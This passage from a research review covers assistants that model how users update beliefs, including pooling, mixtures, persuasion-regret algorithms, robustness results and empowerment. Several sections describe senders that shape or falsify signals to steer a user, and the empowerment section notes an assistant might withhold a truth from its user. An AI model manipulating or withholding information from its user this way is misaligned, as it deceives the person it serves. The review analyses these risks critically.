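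For this reason, Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users. They report results for the whole group, such as a correlation of 0.34 between people's ability alone and their ability with AI. They also checked whether solo ability was stable, using participants who had answered a second set of three questions alone. After correcting for noise, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets, so solo ability seems to be a real trait even though three questions measure it badly.

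This part of their study measures ability rather than updating, but it suggests that an assistant with a few observations of each of several hundred people could learn how update rules are distributed. It could then use that distribution as a starting point for the next user, even without a trustworthy model of anyone in the pool.

Many observations are less useful if they come from few people. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) faced this problem in *The Convention Gap*, a study of the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but learn about their own only through a limited set of hints. The researchers calculated how often each play should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning, and subtracted the actual failure rate. To see whether this gap changed with experience, they used a partially pooled model that gave each player a separate starting level and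 rate of change.

For games between people, the model used 415 observations from 20 players and estimated that the gap grew by 0.18 percentage points per game. For people with AI partners, it used 1,376 observations from only ten participants. This second fit produced 15 divergent transitions, which are warnings that the software may have missed part of the range of plausible values. Fukushima and colleagues had decided to report a fit only if it produced none, so they gave no rate of change and drew no conclusion about learning. The small number of participants is a likely cause, since ten people provide little evidence about how much rates of change vary between people, but the study does not establish this.

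The Hanabi gap can show that a partner's choice of hints carried extra information, but not how a player used it, so it is not an update rule either. The researchers' caution would still be worth copying in an assistant, because one that refits its user model automatically could otherwise choose messages using estimates from a failed fit.

### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half of the people in the corridor are regulars and half are newcomers who don't know where the fountain is. After hearing "fountain", regulars turn right with probability 0.78 and newcomers with probability 0.42, so 60% of all people turn right. The share would be the same if everyone updated at half strength. A phone that pools all the data and fits a single α would therefore estimate 0.5 and predict the overall share of right turns perfectly.

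However, the fitted model matches neither group: it predicts that "fountain" will leave a visitor with a belief of 0.625 in the café, but a regular ends at 0.85 and a newcomer at 0.40. The phone would therefore give regulars more evidence than they need and overestimate what newcomers have learned.

If each person visits only once, a designer cannot detect the mistake, however many people visit, because both explanations predict the same 60%. With ten visits each, the designer could detect it from the spread in right turns per person, which would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 if everyone were the same and 2.3 if there were two types. A designer should therefore keep each person's records together, even when there are too few to fit a personal model.

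Partial pooling toward an average of 0.5 would eventually separate the two groups, but it starts from a value that fits neither. It is better to start with a *mixture*, which treats the population as a few types of user, each with its own update rule. The phone can assign a new user to a type by applying Bayes' rule to her actions, using each type's share of the pool as its starting probability.

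With equal shares, a visitor who turns right on three visits in a row is a regular with probability 0.86. The phone would typically need about ten visits before the evidence favoured the correct type by 20 to 1. It can benefit sooner by averaging its predictions over the types, weighted by their current probabilities.

A designer can use data from past users to estimate the share of people who belong to each type. The designer starts with a guess at the shares and uses it to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each type. The average probability for each type then becomes its new share, and the designer repeats the calculation with the new shares. The types can come from a psychological theory, as they did in El-Gamal and Grether's study of students.

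### Starting without past users

A new assistant has no past users whose data it can pool. One solution is to simulate them. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) did this for a virtual-reality keyboard that people type on in mid-air. The software had to find a good design for each person by trying out keyboards and measuring performance. Standard methods begin with random designs, so a person may have to type on many bad keyboards first. Earlier methods that learned from previous users needed data from at least ten people, and fresh data whenever the task or interface changed.

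Liao and colleagues instead used established models of human movement to generate a varied population of artificial typists. One of these models, Fitts' law, uses a target's distance and size to predict how long it takes to reach. They then trained a neural network on the artificial typists to choose which design to try next, given the results so far. In a study with real users, this method personalised the keyboard in significantly fewer attempts than a standard optimiser and outperformed setting the keyboard by hand.

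The method improves typing performance without estimating how anyone updates beliefs. It doesn't estimate the typist's movement parameters either, because several combinations of parameters can produce the same behaviour. A designer could use the same approach for an assistant by simulating linear updaters, people who forget and people who ignore some messages, but it would be hard to know how common each should be. Researchers have measured the parameters of Fitts' law across many devices and conditions, whereas the best-fitting update rule changes with the task and even with the wording of the evidence.

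Another solution is to have a language model describe the types. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) used 2,058 written personas, each based on a real person in the United States who had answered more than 500 questions. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each persona was to give each of four answers to every question in a different survey. The personas then served as the types in a mixture. A few answers from a new person were enough to update the probability of each persona and predict the person's other answers, without earlier data on those questions.

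The researchers tested this on an international survey of values by predicting people's answers to five questions after asking them up to 86 others. They estimated the share of each persona from 70,767 people and tested the predictions on another 17,692. The table shows the log loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Giving all four answers equal probability would score 1.386.

| Questions asked | Personas, questions chosen for each person | Personas, same questions for everyone | Best conventional adaptive test |
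|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.044 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.015 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.011 |
| 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

The personas predicted people's answers slightly better than conventional tests, which had been fitted to data on each question from all 70,767 people. The personas' log loss of 1.019 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.36 for the answer a person gave, compared with 0.35 for the best conventional test.

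When everyone received the same questions, predictions were best after 20 questions and got worse as the researchers asked more. This did not happen with simulated people whose answers came from the personas. Real people do not match any persona exactly, but Bayes' rule still makes the software increasingly certain about which ones fit. Choosing questions for each person can add to the problem. If the first few answers point to the wrong personas, the software selects later questions to distinguish between those and may never return to the right ones.

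Early mistakes do much more harm when the predictions for each type are overconfident. Wang and colleagues replaced each persona's estimated probabilities with its single most likely answer, plus a 10% chance of any other. When everyone got the same questions, the log loss then rose from 1.03 after five questions to 1.42 after 50, which is worse than treating all four answers as equally likely. This is a reason for an assistant to assume a realistic rate of slips for every type of user, so that one odd turn doesn't determine which type it assigns to someone.

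The large number of personas mattered less. Grouping them into 200 types hardly changed the results, and even 50 types gave only slightly worse predictions.

This study predicts people's values, not how they update their beliefs. Extending it to update rules would be risky if a language model had to supply them, because Liu and colleagues found that such models predicted more rational choices than people made. If every persona had that fault, changing the personas' shares could not correct it. It would be safer to have a language model suggest possible types, and to estimate their update rules from real behaviour.

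### Who is served worst

The errors in the first table are averages over the whole population. Under partial pooling, someone at a distance $d$ from the mean has an expected squared error of $w^2\sigma^2/n+(1-w)^2d^2$. The next table uses the same numbers as before, with a mean of 0.5 and five readings per person.

| User's real α | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
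|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.65 | 0.072 | 0.0225 | 0.017 |
| 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| 1.00 | 0.072 | 0.250 | 0.149 |

Pooling helps typical users most. It roughly doubles the error for the person in the last row, who follows Bayes' rule in a population that mostly doesn't. After five readings, the assistant will on average estimate her α as 0.62 and will tend to send her stronger evidence than she needs.

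In this example, partial pooling is worse than no pooling for anyone whose update strength is more than 0.34 from the mean. If update strengths follow a bell curve, that is about 2% of people like those in the pool. But if the designer recruited nobody from a group that updates differently, every member of that group could be this far from the mean, and the average error in the pool would not show it.

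Mixtures have a similar problem with rare types. Suppose nine in ten past visitors to the corridor were regulars. A newcomer hears "fountain" and walks straight on. With equal shares, the phone would give the newcomer's rule a probability of 0.725, but with these shares it gives 0.23. She has to walk past three times in a row before the newcomer's rule becomes more probable than the regular's. Until then, the phone mostly treats her as someone who knows where the fountain is. Learning the shares from past users makes this worse for anyone whose type was rare among them, because that type's share can fall almost to zero. A designer can set a minimum share for every type, or have the phone ask whether she has been in the building before.

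Heavy users can also dominate pooled data. In the Hanabi games with AI partners, two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. Fukushima and colleagues therefore calculated the gap with every play weighted equally, which gave 16.4 percentage points, and with every participant weighted equally, which gave 14.6. The difference was modest here, but an assistant that weights every action equally could end up with a model of its few most frequent users, who probably need it least.

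Pooled data collected with an old assistant may also describe its users' behaviour poorly once a new one replaces it, because how well someone uses a message can depend on who chose it. People in the Hanabi study chose cards with a similar literal risk whichever of three AI partners they had, but their plays failed 14.4% of the time with one partner and 34.4% with another. People who had played with both showed the same pattern.

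An assistant can also try to recognise when a user is unlike the pool. Liao and colleagues included a novelty detector that estimates how different a real typist is from the simulated ones. The more unusual the typist, the more the software relies on a standard optimiser that was not trained on the simulations. This protects unusual users from a misleading starting point, but they must still supply more data than other users for the same quality of help.

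The navigation study drew on a narrow pool. Eleven of the twelve participants were men, and everyone read the names of objects on a screen. A blind person may know a building by its sounds, doors and floor surfaces, so a model built from these participants' pooled data could be wrong about which landmarks she uses.

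## Choosing what to show while the update rule is uncertain

After a few journeys, and even with pooled data from other people, an assistant may still be unsure how a user updates her beliefs, but it has to show her something. Messages that would reveal a lot about her update rule may not be the ones that help her most.

### A message that tests update strength

*Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how one message can test whether the bias of a user who follows the linear rule is above or below a threshold. The paper defines bias as $w=1-\alpha$, so a Bayesian has a bias of 0 and someone who never changes her mind has a bias of 1. The sender designs a message that would leave someone with a bias exactly at the threshold indifferent between two actions. The action the user takes then shows which side of the threshold she is on.

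Take the user on her way to the lift. Her starting belief that it is broken is $\mu_0=0.25$, and the lift and the stairs look equally good to her at a belief of $\mu^*=0.60$. If a warning would raise a Bayesian's belief to $\mu_G$, someone with bias τ ends at $\tau\mu_0+(1-\tau)\mu_G$. Setting this equal to $\mu^*$ gives

$$\mu_G=\frac{\mu^*-\tau\mu_0}{1-\tau}$$

To test whether α is above 0.7, the sender sets τ to 0.3, so the warning has to bring a Bayesian's belief to 0.75. The user's α is at least 0.7 if she then takes the stairs, and at most 0.7 if she carries on to the lift.

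The strength of a warning depends on how often it is a false alarm. In this model the sender knows whether the lift works. It always warns when the lift is broken and sometimes warns when the lift works. Otherwise it gives an all-clear, which takes a Bayesian's belief that the lift is broken to zero. A Bayesian's belief after the message must on average equal her belief before it, so the probability of a warning is $\mu_0/\mu_G$. Here that is one third, so the sender gives a false alarm on one in nine of the days when the lift works.

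An all-clear reveals nothing about the user's bias, because everyone who hears it takes the lift. The sender therefore repeats the procedure on separate days until the first warning. The expected number of rounds is one divided by the probability of a warning:

$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_0}=\frac{\mu^*-\tau\mu_0}{\mu_0(1-\tau)}=\frac{\mu^*-\mu_0}{\mu_0(1-\tau)}+1$$

For the lift this is 0.35/0.175 + 1, or three rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that no other procedure can answer the question in fewer expected rounds, even one that changes its messages as it goes. The expected number of rounds rises from 2.4 at τ = 0 to 4 at τ = 0.533. Above that the test is impossible, because even conclusive evidence would not persuade such a person to take the stairs.

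To estimate α itself, the sender can use binary search, testing the middle of the possible range and discarding half of it each time. If α is between 0.467 and 1, four tests would narrow it to a range 0.033 wide and take about 10 to 16 journeys.

This is much faster than estimating α by watching ordinary choices, but much of the speed comes from assuming that the user never takes the wrong action. If she did so one time in ten, a single response would favour one side of the threshold by at most nine to one. The sender must also know the user's starting belief and indifference point, and the user must know how often the warnings are false.

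The test can work even if she doesn't follow the linear rule. If she follows Grether's rule and gives new evidence half its proper weight, she switches to the stairs when the evidence would bring a Bayesian's belief to 0.87, so binary search would settle on an α of 0.56. That α gives the right warning strength for this decision, although the fitted rule would still mispredict her response to conclusive evidence.

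An honest assistant should not send false alarms just to learn about its user. It could instead wait for a day when its real evidence would bring a Bayesian's belief to 0.75.

### Learning without losing the action

A sender who is only testing doesn't mind if the user ignores a warning. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) study a sender that wants to learn α and also wants the user to take a particular action as often as possible. They measure its performance by *regret*, the total payoff it loses over $T$ rounds compared with a sender that knew α from the start:

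$$\text{Regret}=T\,V(\alpha)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\Big]$$

Here $V(\alpha)$ is the best average payoff per round when α is known, and $v_t$ is the payoff the sender gets in round $t$. In the simplest version, $v_t$ is 1 if the user takes the desired action and 0 otherwise.

Their worked example has the same numbers as the lift warning, with a true α of 0.7. Suppose the sender wants her on the stairs whether or not the lift works:

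| α the sender assumes | Belief the warning would give a Bayesian | Chance of a warning | Does the warning work? | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.26 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | No | 0.33 |

A warning that is slightly too weak achieves nothing, while one that is too strong still works but can't be used as often. Assuming 0.8 is therefore ten times as harmful as assuming 0.6, although both are wrong by the same amount.

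Binary search does not account for this difference. Pan and colleagues propose a *safe exploration* algorithm that starts from the lowest possible α, where warnings are strongest, and raises α in steps until a value fails. It then returns to the last value that worked and squares the step size.

In the lift example, the search for α starts at 0.467. A step of 1/2 takes it to 0.967, where the warning is too weak. A step of 1/4 from 0.467 takes it to 0.717, where the warning also fails. With steps of 1/16, the warnings at 0.529, 0.592 and 0.654 all work, so α must be between 0.654 and 0.717. The next phase climbs from 0.654 in steps of 1/256.

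In each phase, the algorithm tries at most one value that is too high, and the small losses from the other values add up to no more than a constant. Regret therefore grows with the number of phases, which is proportional to log log T because squaring shrinks the steps quickly. The algorithm needs at most five phases for a thousand rounds and at most six for a million. Binary search uses 20 tests for a thousand rounds and 40 for a million, and any of them may fail, so its regret can grow like log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log log T.

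For one person, though, the two methods perform about equally well. In the lift example, the sender loses about four successful warnings with either method while narrowing α to a range 0.004 wide. Safe exploration does better after that, because its next phase narrows the range 256-fold and loses at most about one and a half more successes. But that phase could take 256 warnings, or about 770 journeys.

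### When the assistant is on the user's side

The sender in this work pursues its own aims. Pan and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Both sides dislike fraud, but the marketplace also wants to protect its reputation, while each merchant pays for the extra checks.

An assistant that shares the user's aims would have her take the stairs only when the lift is broken. If it knows the lift is broken, it can show her its strongest evidence with no downside, so it does not face the trade-off that safe exploration is designed to handle.

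The trade-off is different when the assistant is unsure about the lift, because a warning of the wrong strength can then cause a needless climb or a wasted walk. The assistant can still approach the right strength from the side where mistakes do less harm, but it has to judge that harm by its effect on the user. It should start with strong warnings if the danger is an open lift shaft, and with weak ones if a needless climb would exhaust her. The log log T guarantee does not automatically apply, because its proof is based on the sender's payoff.

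The paper also shows that if a user follows the linear rule with α no greater than 1, messages from even a self-interested sender never leave her worse off on average than no messages. In the lift example, a slow updater changes her plan only when the evidence more than justifies it. The guarantee does not extend to a user who overreacts. With an α of 1.3, evidence that should raise her belief from 0.25 to 0.55 raises it to 0.64, and she takes the stairs when she should not.

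A self-interested sender that learns a user's α may help or harm her. In an example with three possible actions, a user with an α of 0.2 gains 0.33 on average from a sender that knows her α and nothing from one that assumes she is Bayesian. With an α of one third, she gains 0.25 from the sender that knows her α and 0.30 from the one that assumes she is Bayesian. This is a reason to be careful about who gets access to a fitted user model.

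### Average, worst case or no change

An assistant can also choose a message without knowing which update rule the user follows. It can minimise the average error across its candidate rules, minimise the largest error under any of them, or show the observation unaltered.

These can lead to three different choices. Return to the spacecraft's tilt indicator, and suppose the true tilt is 10 degrees. The assistant gives a probability of 0.8 to a player who sees tilts correctly ($g=1$) and 0.2 to one who sees 60% of them ($g=0.6$). The average squared error is smallest if it shows a tilt of

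$$x=10\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}=10\times\frac{0.92}{0.872}=10.6$$

The largest possible error is smallest when the two players' errors are equal and opposite, at $x=20/(1+0.6)=12.5$.

| Method | Tilt shown | Belief if g = 1 | Belief if g = 0.6 | Average squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0° | 10.0° | 6.0° | 3.2 | 4.0° |
| Average | 10.6° | 10.6° | 6.3° | 2.9 | 3.7° |
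| Worst case | 12.5° | 12.5° | 7.5° | 6.3 | 2.5° |

Averaging hardly helps the player who needs help, because the assistant assigns that player a low probability. Choosing for the worst case helps that player more, but it doubles the average squared error and gives the more likely player a false reading. It also depends heavily on which candidates the designer includes. If the designer adds a player with $g=0.4$ and a probability of only 0.01, the worst-case display rises to 14.3 degrees, while the average one stays at 10.6.

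Averaging has a longer history in assistance where the user's goal is unknown. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) notes that most earlier systems gave no help until they could confidently predict one goal. Its method helps with all the possible goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities, and never works against the user to gather information. An assistant that averaged over update rules in this way would learn from whatever the user did, but wouldn't choose messages to test her.

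A cautious assistant can also minimise its worst-case *regret*. Its regret under each candidate is the difference between its result and the best result it could have achieved if it had known that candidate was correct. For the tilt indicator, minimising worst-case regret gives the same answer as minimising worst-case error, because an assistant that knew $g$ could always reduce the error to zero.

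The two methods differ when some users would give a poor result whatever the assistant did. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) describes a job candidate who chooses which referees a recruiter will hear from. A short contract is worth 0.1 to her and a long one 1, but she doesn't know whether this recruiter would ever offer a long one. If she plans for the worst case, that the recruiter would not, she is guaranteed about 0.07 but gives up at least 0.4 if a long contract was possible. Revealing everything would earn her 0.5 from a recruiter who offers long contracts and 0.05 from one who doesn't, which is only about 0.02 less than the worst-case plan guarantees.

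### What the robustness theorems support

Economists and computer scientists have proved several results about senders who are unsure how a receiver will respond. Most of these senders have their own aims, so designers need to be careful when applying the results to an assistant.

In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) show that a persuader can often add a small safety margin and lose little by it. In their example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction, and a judge who starts with a 0.3 belief in guilt convicts at 0.5. If the judge is a perfect Bayesian, the prosecutor's best policy raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5 and wins 60% of the time. If the judge's belief might be off by up to 0.05, the prosecutor can aim for 0.55 and still win about 55% of the time. The margin works when every action is the single best one in some state, which is true of the lift and the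 stairs. But it protects only against small errors, and the user with an α of 0.7 ended 0.105 below her phone's target, more than twice the 0.05 margin in this example.

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) considers a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule but chooses between two actions somewhat randomly. If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, one policy gives the sender at least half the payoff it could get if it knew how random those choices were. That policy reports the less favourable states truthfully and combines the favourable ones into one message. If the payoff does depend on the state, in some problems no policy can guarantee any fixed fraction.

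Which action a helpful assistant should encourage depends on the state, so the assistant can't rely on the guarantee of one half. The negative result does not apply directly either, because it assumes a sender who never prefers the receiver's default action. A phone designed to get the user to take a working lift violates that assumption.

*Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) has the result closest to an assistant's situation. The sender knows a quantity $x$ and wants the receiver's estimate to be close to $kx$. The receiver's estimate may be anywhere within a distance ε of the Bayesian one, and the sender plans for the worst case. If $k=1$, the sender wants the receiver to know the truth and should reveal everything, however large ε is. The worst squared error is then ε², and withholding information could only increase it. For many other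 values of $k$, full disclosure can be worse for the sender than silence if ε is large enough.

This is a good argument for showing the unaltered observation when the assistant and the user want the same thing. But it assumes that the size of the user's possible error does not depend on what she is shown. A blind walker who hears a list of thirty objects may absorb none of them, and a pilot who perceives every tilt as 60% of its true size makes larger errors at larger tilts. In these cases the assistant has a reason to select or alter what it shows, if it has good evidence about the error.

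### Noticing that no candidate fits

All these methods except showing the unaltered observation depend on the list of candidate rules. If the user's rule is not on the list, the assistant needs some way to find out.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone that has to avoid a walking person. The drone predicts her path by assuming that she is noisily rational, with a parameter β that sets how reliably she picks the best-looking action. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the drone's confidence in its own model, although researchers usually treat it as a fact about the person. The drone updates β by Bayes' rule after every step.

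High values of β gain probability when she moves as predicted, and the drone's predictions stay narrow. If she does something unexpected, low values gain probability, the predictions spread out, and the drone gives her more room. The method needs only about ten candidate values of β. Between updates, the distribution drifts back toward uniform, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

The researchers flew simulated drones among 48 recorded walks by 16 people. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drones' model. The drone that updated its confidence in the model almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from people than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, and still reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, it was several seconds faster than the others while keeping similar distances.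 When the model was right, it performed no worse than the others. Because the walks were recordings, the people could not react to the drones.

A phone could do the same with a user model. Suppose its rule predicts each of a user's turns correctly with probability 0.9 if the rule is right, and does no better than a coin toss if it is wrong. If the phone starts 90% confident that the rule is right, three wrong predictions in a row reduce its confidence to 7%.

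Milder misfits take longer to detect. The half-strength updater in the corridor turns right with probability 0.6 after hearing "fountain", while the phone's two rules predict 0.78 and 0.42. Over many visits, both rules predict her turns slightly worse than a coin toss would, but it would typically take about 66 turns for the evidence to favour the coin toss over the better rule by 20 to 1.

A designer who checks the fit after every turn also needs to guard against false alarms, because with enough checks the fit will eventually look bad by chance. One solution is to track how many times more probable the user's actions are under a coin toss than under the rule. If the rule is correct, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires this kind of guarantee for models of any system. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025)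 tracks how well a model predicts over time and can compare the model with a trusted baseline.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* shows that a monitor that only scores predictions can miss systematic errors. Suppose a phone always predicts a right turn with probability 0.6, but the user turns right every morning and only one time in five in the evening. If she makes as many morning trips as evening trips, she turns right 60% of the time overall, so the phone's average score is the same as if the model were correct. A designer would have to look at mornings and evenings separately to see the problem.

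Detecting that the assumed update rule is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot that learns less from a correction when none of its hypotheses explains it. This greatly reduced unintended learning, but the robot still couldn't work out what the person had meant. The drone at least had a safe response to low confidence, which was to keep its distance. An assistant that chooses messages has no response that is safe in every case. It could stop altering what it shows or ask the user what she believes, but a phone that has to pick one word can't avoid the choice.

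### Helping without a user model

An assistant can also help without modelling how the user thinks. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained an assistant to help people control a simulated craft and a real robot with no model of the users' goals or behaviour.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the user's goal with *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between her action $a$ and a future state $s^+$, given the present state $s$:

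$$I(a;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to choose left or right, but a cart blocks one way, so she ends up in the same place whatever she chooses. Her empowerment is zero. If a robot moves the cart, her choice determines where she goes, and her empowerment rises to one bit. The robot can do this without knowing which way she wants to go.

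The assistant learns from experience to estimate this quantity and to take actions that increase it over time. In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant worked with simulated people. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the goal | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
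| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, trying to infer the goal worked much worse than acting at random, so avoiding the inference can help. A theorem in the same paper shows that high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if the person acts for the long term, can reach every state and is equally likely to have any of a very broad range of goals. The guarantee therefore covers the average over those goals and may not hold for her actual goal.

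In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant. They used a language model to find easily predicted stretches of code in programs people had written. They then trained the assistant to complete such a stretch and stop where the next step became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = .015). Participants also accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

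But empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. Helping one person can also take options from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates this with a bystander whose actions all end up having the same result.

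A more basic problem for an assistant that chooses information is that the 2024 method assumes the person and the assistant see the same state, so it cannot represent a false belief. Suppose the user at the fork wants coffee and doesn't know that the café is closed. She turns left with probability 0.82, but would do so with probability 0.10 if she knew. Her empowerment, counting only where this turn takes her, falls from 0.68 bits to 0.47 bits when she learns the truth, because her behaviour becomes more predictable. An assistant that maximised this number would therefore have a reason not to tell her.

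The coding assistant has a similar limitation. Its language model implicitly models what programmers tend to write, but does not separately estimate what this programmer believes. If she starts typing a command to reinstall a module that is already installed, the rest of the command is easy to predict, and the assistant may well finish it for her.

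## Users whose updating changes while they are being helped

Most of the methods described so far learn an update rule from what a user has already done, then use it to choose what to show next. Reddy and colleagues say that for ASE, this requires that neither the user's policy for a given task nor their update rule changes once the assistant starts altering observations. They add that if users adapt, this "tends to improve performance, rather than hurt it".

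Adaptation could help a user learn more from the same message. Suppose she is equally likely to be at the café or the lift. Both places have plants, but only the café has a fountain, and her phone names the fountain whenever its detector reports one. At first, hearing "plant" leaves her belief that she is at the lift at 0.5. After a few weeks, she notices that the phone always names the fountain when it can, so "plant" means that the detector didn't report one. The detector reports no fountain with probability 0.15 at the café and 0.9 at the lift, so her belief that she is at the lift should rise to 0.86, which is higher than the phone's user model predicts.

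The evidence for the reply is thin, though. Each of the 12 participants spent only a few minutes with the assistant in each game. The sharp improvement when assistance began shows that it worked before people had time to adapt, but is little evidence of what adaptation does later. In the spacecraft and navigation studies, participants always used the trained assistant last, so nobody did the task without it afterwards. Half of the drivers drove unassisted after having help, but the published comparison combines their results with those of the drivers who drove unassisted first. None of the studies with people measured beliefs, so they could not have detected a change in the update rule.

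### A new belief or a new rule

A user's beliefs change all the time even when her rule for updating them is fixed. The rule has changed only if the same prior belief, action and message now lead to a different new belief.

Suppose she thinks the probability that she is at the café is 0.2, and the phone says "fountain". In March this raises her belief to 0.68. By June she has noticed several mistakes and trusts the phone's detector less, so the same word raises her belief from 0.2 to only 0.44. A phone that tracks only her beliefs about her position would register this as a change in her update rule.

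If the phone also tracked her opinion of the detector, her updates would fit Bayes' rule throughout. The designer can therefore turn a changing rule into a fixed one by including in the state whatever is changing. This is worth doing if the designer can predict how the added part will change. Otherwise, the phone must estimate one more hidden quantity from the same few turns.

### How an altered display retrains its reader

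The assistant can itself change how a user updates. Suppose a pilot reads her spacecraft's tilt indicator correctly, but the assistant wrongly assumes she sees only 80% of any tilt, so it shows her 12.5 degrees for every 10. At first she overcorrects, but she learns from the results to discount the display by a fifth. If the assistant is then switched off, she will at first read a true 10-degree tilt as 8 degrees.

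| Stage | True tilt | Tilt shown | Share of the shown tilt she perceives | Tilt she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistance | 10° | 10° | 100% | 10° |
| Assistance begins | 10° | 12.5° | 100% | 12.5° |
| She has adapted | 10° | 12.5° | 80% | 10° |
| Assistance ends | 10° | 10° | 80% | 8° |

The assistant's model was wrong at first but is now correct. If the designer refitted it to the pilot's recent flights, it would appear to have been right from the start. A test with the assistant switched off would also seem to prove its value, since her error is zero with it and 20% without it. The last two rows would be the same for a pilot who had always seen 80% of the tilt, so the designer can tell the two pilots apart only by using records from before the assistance began.

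People do recalibrate in this way when they move their hands. In *Visuomotor Learning Enhanced by Augmenting Instantaneous Trajectory Error Feedback during Reaching* (2013), Patton, Wei and colleagues asked 16 adults to reach for targets with an arm they couldn't see. A cursor showed the hand's movement rotated by 30 degrees. Over 390 movements, participants reduced their errors by 68% on average. When the researchers removed the rotation, people missed in the opposite direction, and this after-effect faded over the next 165 movements. A user who loses an altered display may therefore recover, but a pilot might not get that many attempts.

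Patton and colleagues also tested whether exaggerating people's errors made them learn faster. If someone corrects a fraction $k$ of the error they see, and the screen multiplies the error by $G$, then

$$e_{t+1}=(1-kG)\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the real error on movement $t$. An earlier experiment had put $k$ at about 0.32, so multiplying errors by 3.1 should have removed nearly all of the error after one movement. Doubling the errors did speed up learning, with a time constant about a third shorter than the control group's. But the group whose errors were multiplied by 3.1 learned no faster than the control group.

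Patton and colleagues think that these participants became more cautious within about five movements and gave less weight to what they saw. That would be a change in $k$ caused by the display. They also suggest that people may treat very large errors as outliers, which could be a fixed rule that responds less to larger errors. With four people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, an assistant that assumed a constant $k$ would have been badly wrong about the effect of its own exaggeration.

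The order in which people work with and without help can also matter. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation*, Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues (2026) had 32 people lift boxes in two sessions, one with a powered suit that helped bend the elbow. The suit reduced biceps activity by about 31% and, on average, made the boxes feel lighter. But its effect on perceived weight depended strongly on which session came first (F(1, 1591) = 121.98, p < .001), and muscle activity did not explain the difference. A study that always puts the assisted session last cannot detect this order effect.

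In another of their tasks, participants used a label to predict whether a box would be heavy, and the labels' meanings swapped several times. Accuracy recovered more slowly with the suit after some swaps, but the learning rates the researchers fitted to the predictions did not differ (p = .94). An assistant that monitors only a fitted parameter could miss a similar change in its user.

Studies also suggest that people do worse at a task after losing an AI system's help, although none of these studies measured belief updating. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help solved more of the first 12 problems than a control group, but solved fewer and skipped more after losing it. More people had dropped out of the control group in that experiment, which may have exaggerated the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026)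 reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Evidence from medicine is even less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine, but the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

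### Treating a person's understanding as a moving state

An assistant could try to predict how its user will adapt. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, consider someone who is learning to steer a robot arm. They treat her picture of how the arm behaves as a state that changes with experience, just as the arm's position does:

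$$z_{t+1}=f_\phi(z_0,\,x_{0:t+1},\,u_{0:t})$$

Here $z_t$ is her picture of the arm at time $t$, $x$ is the history of the arm's positions, $u$ is the history of her commands, and φ is the set of adjustable numbers in the learning rule $f$. Tian and colleagues present this as a generalisation of ASE, because $z$ can stand for a person's goals or preferences as well as their idea of the physics.

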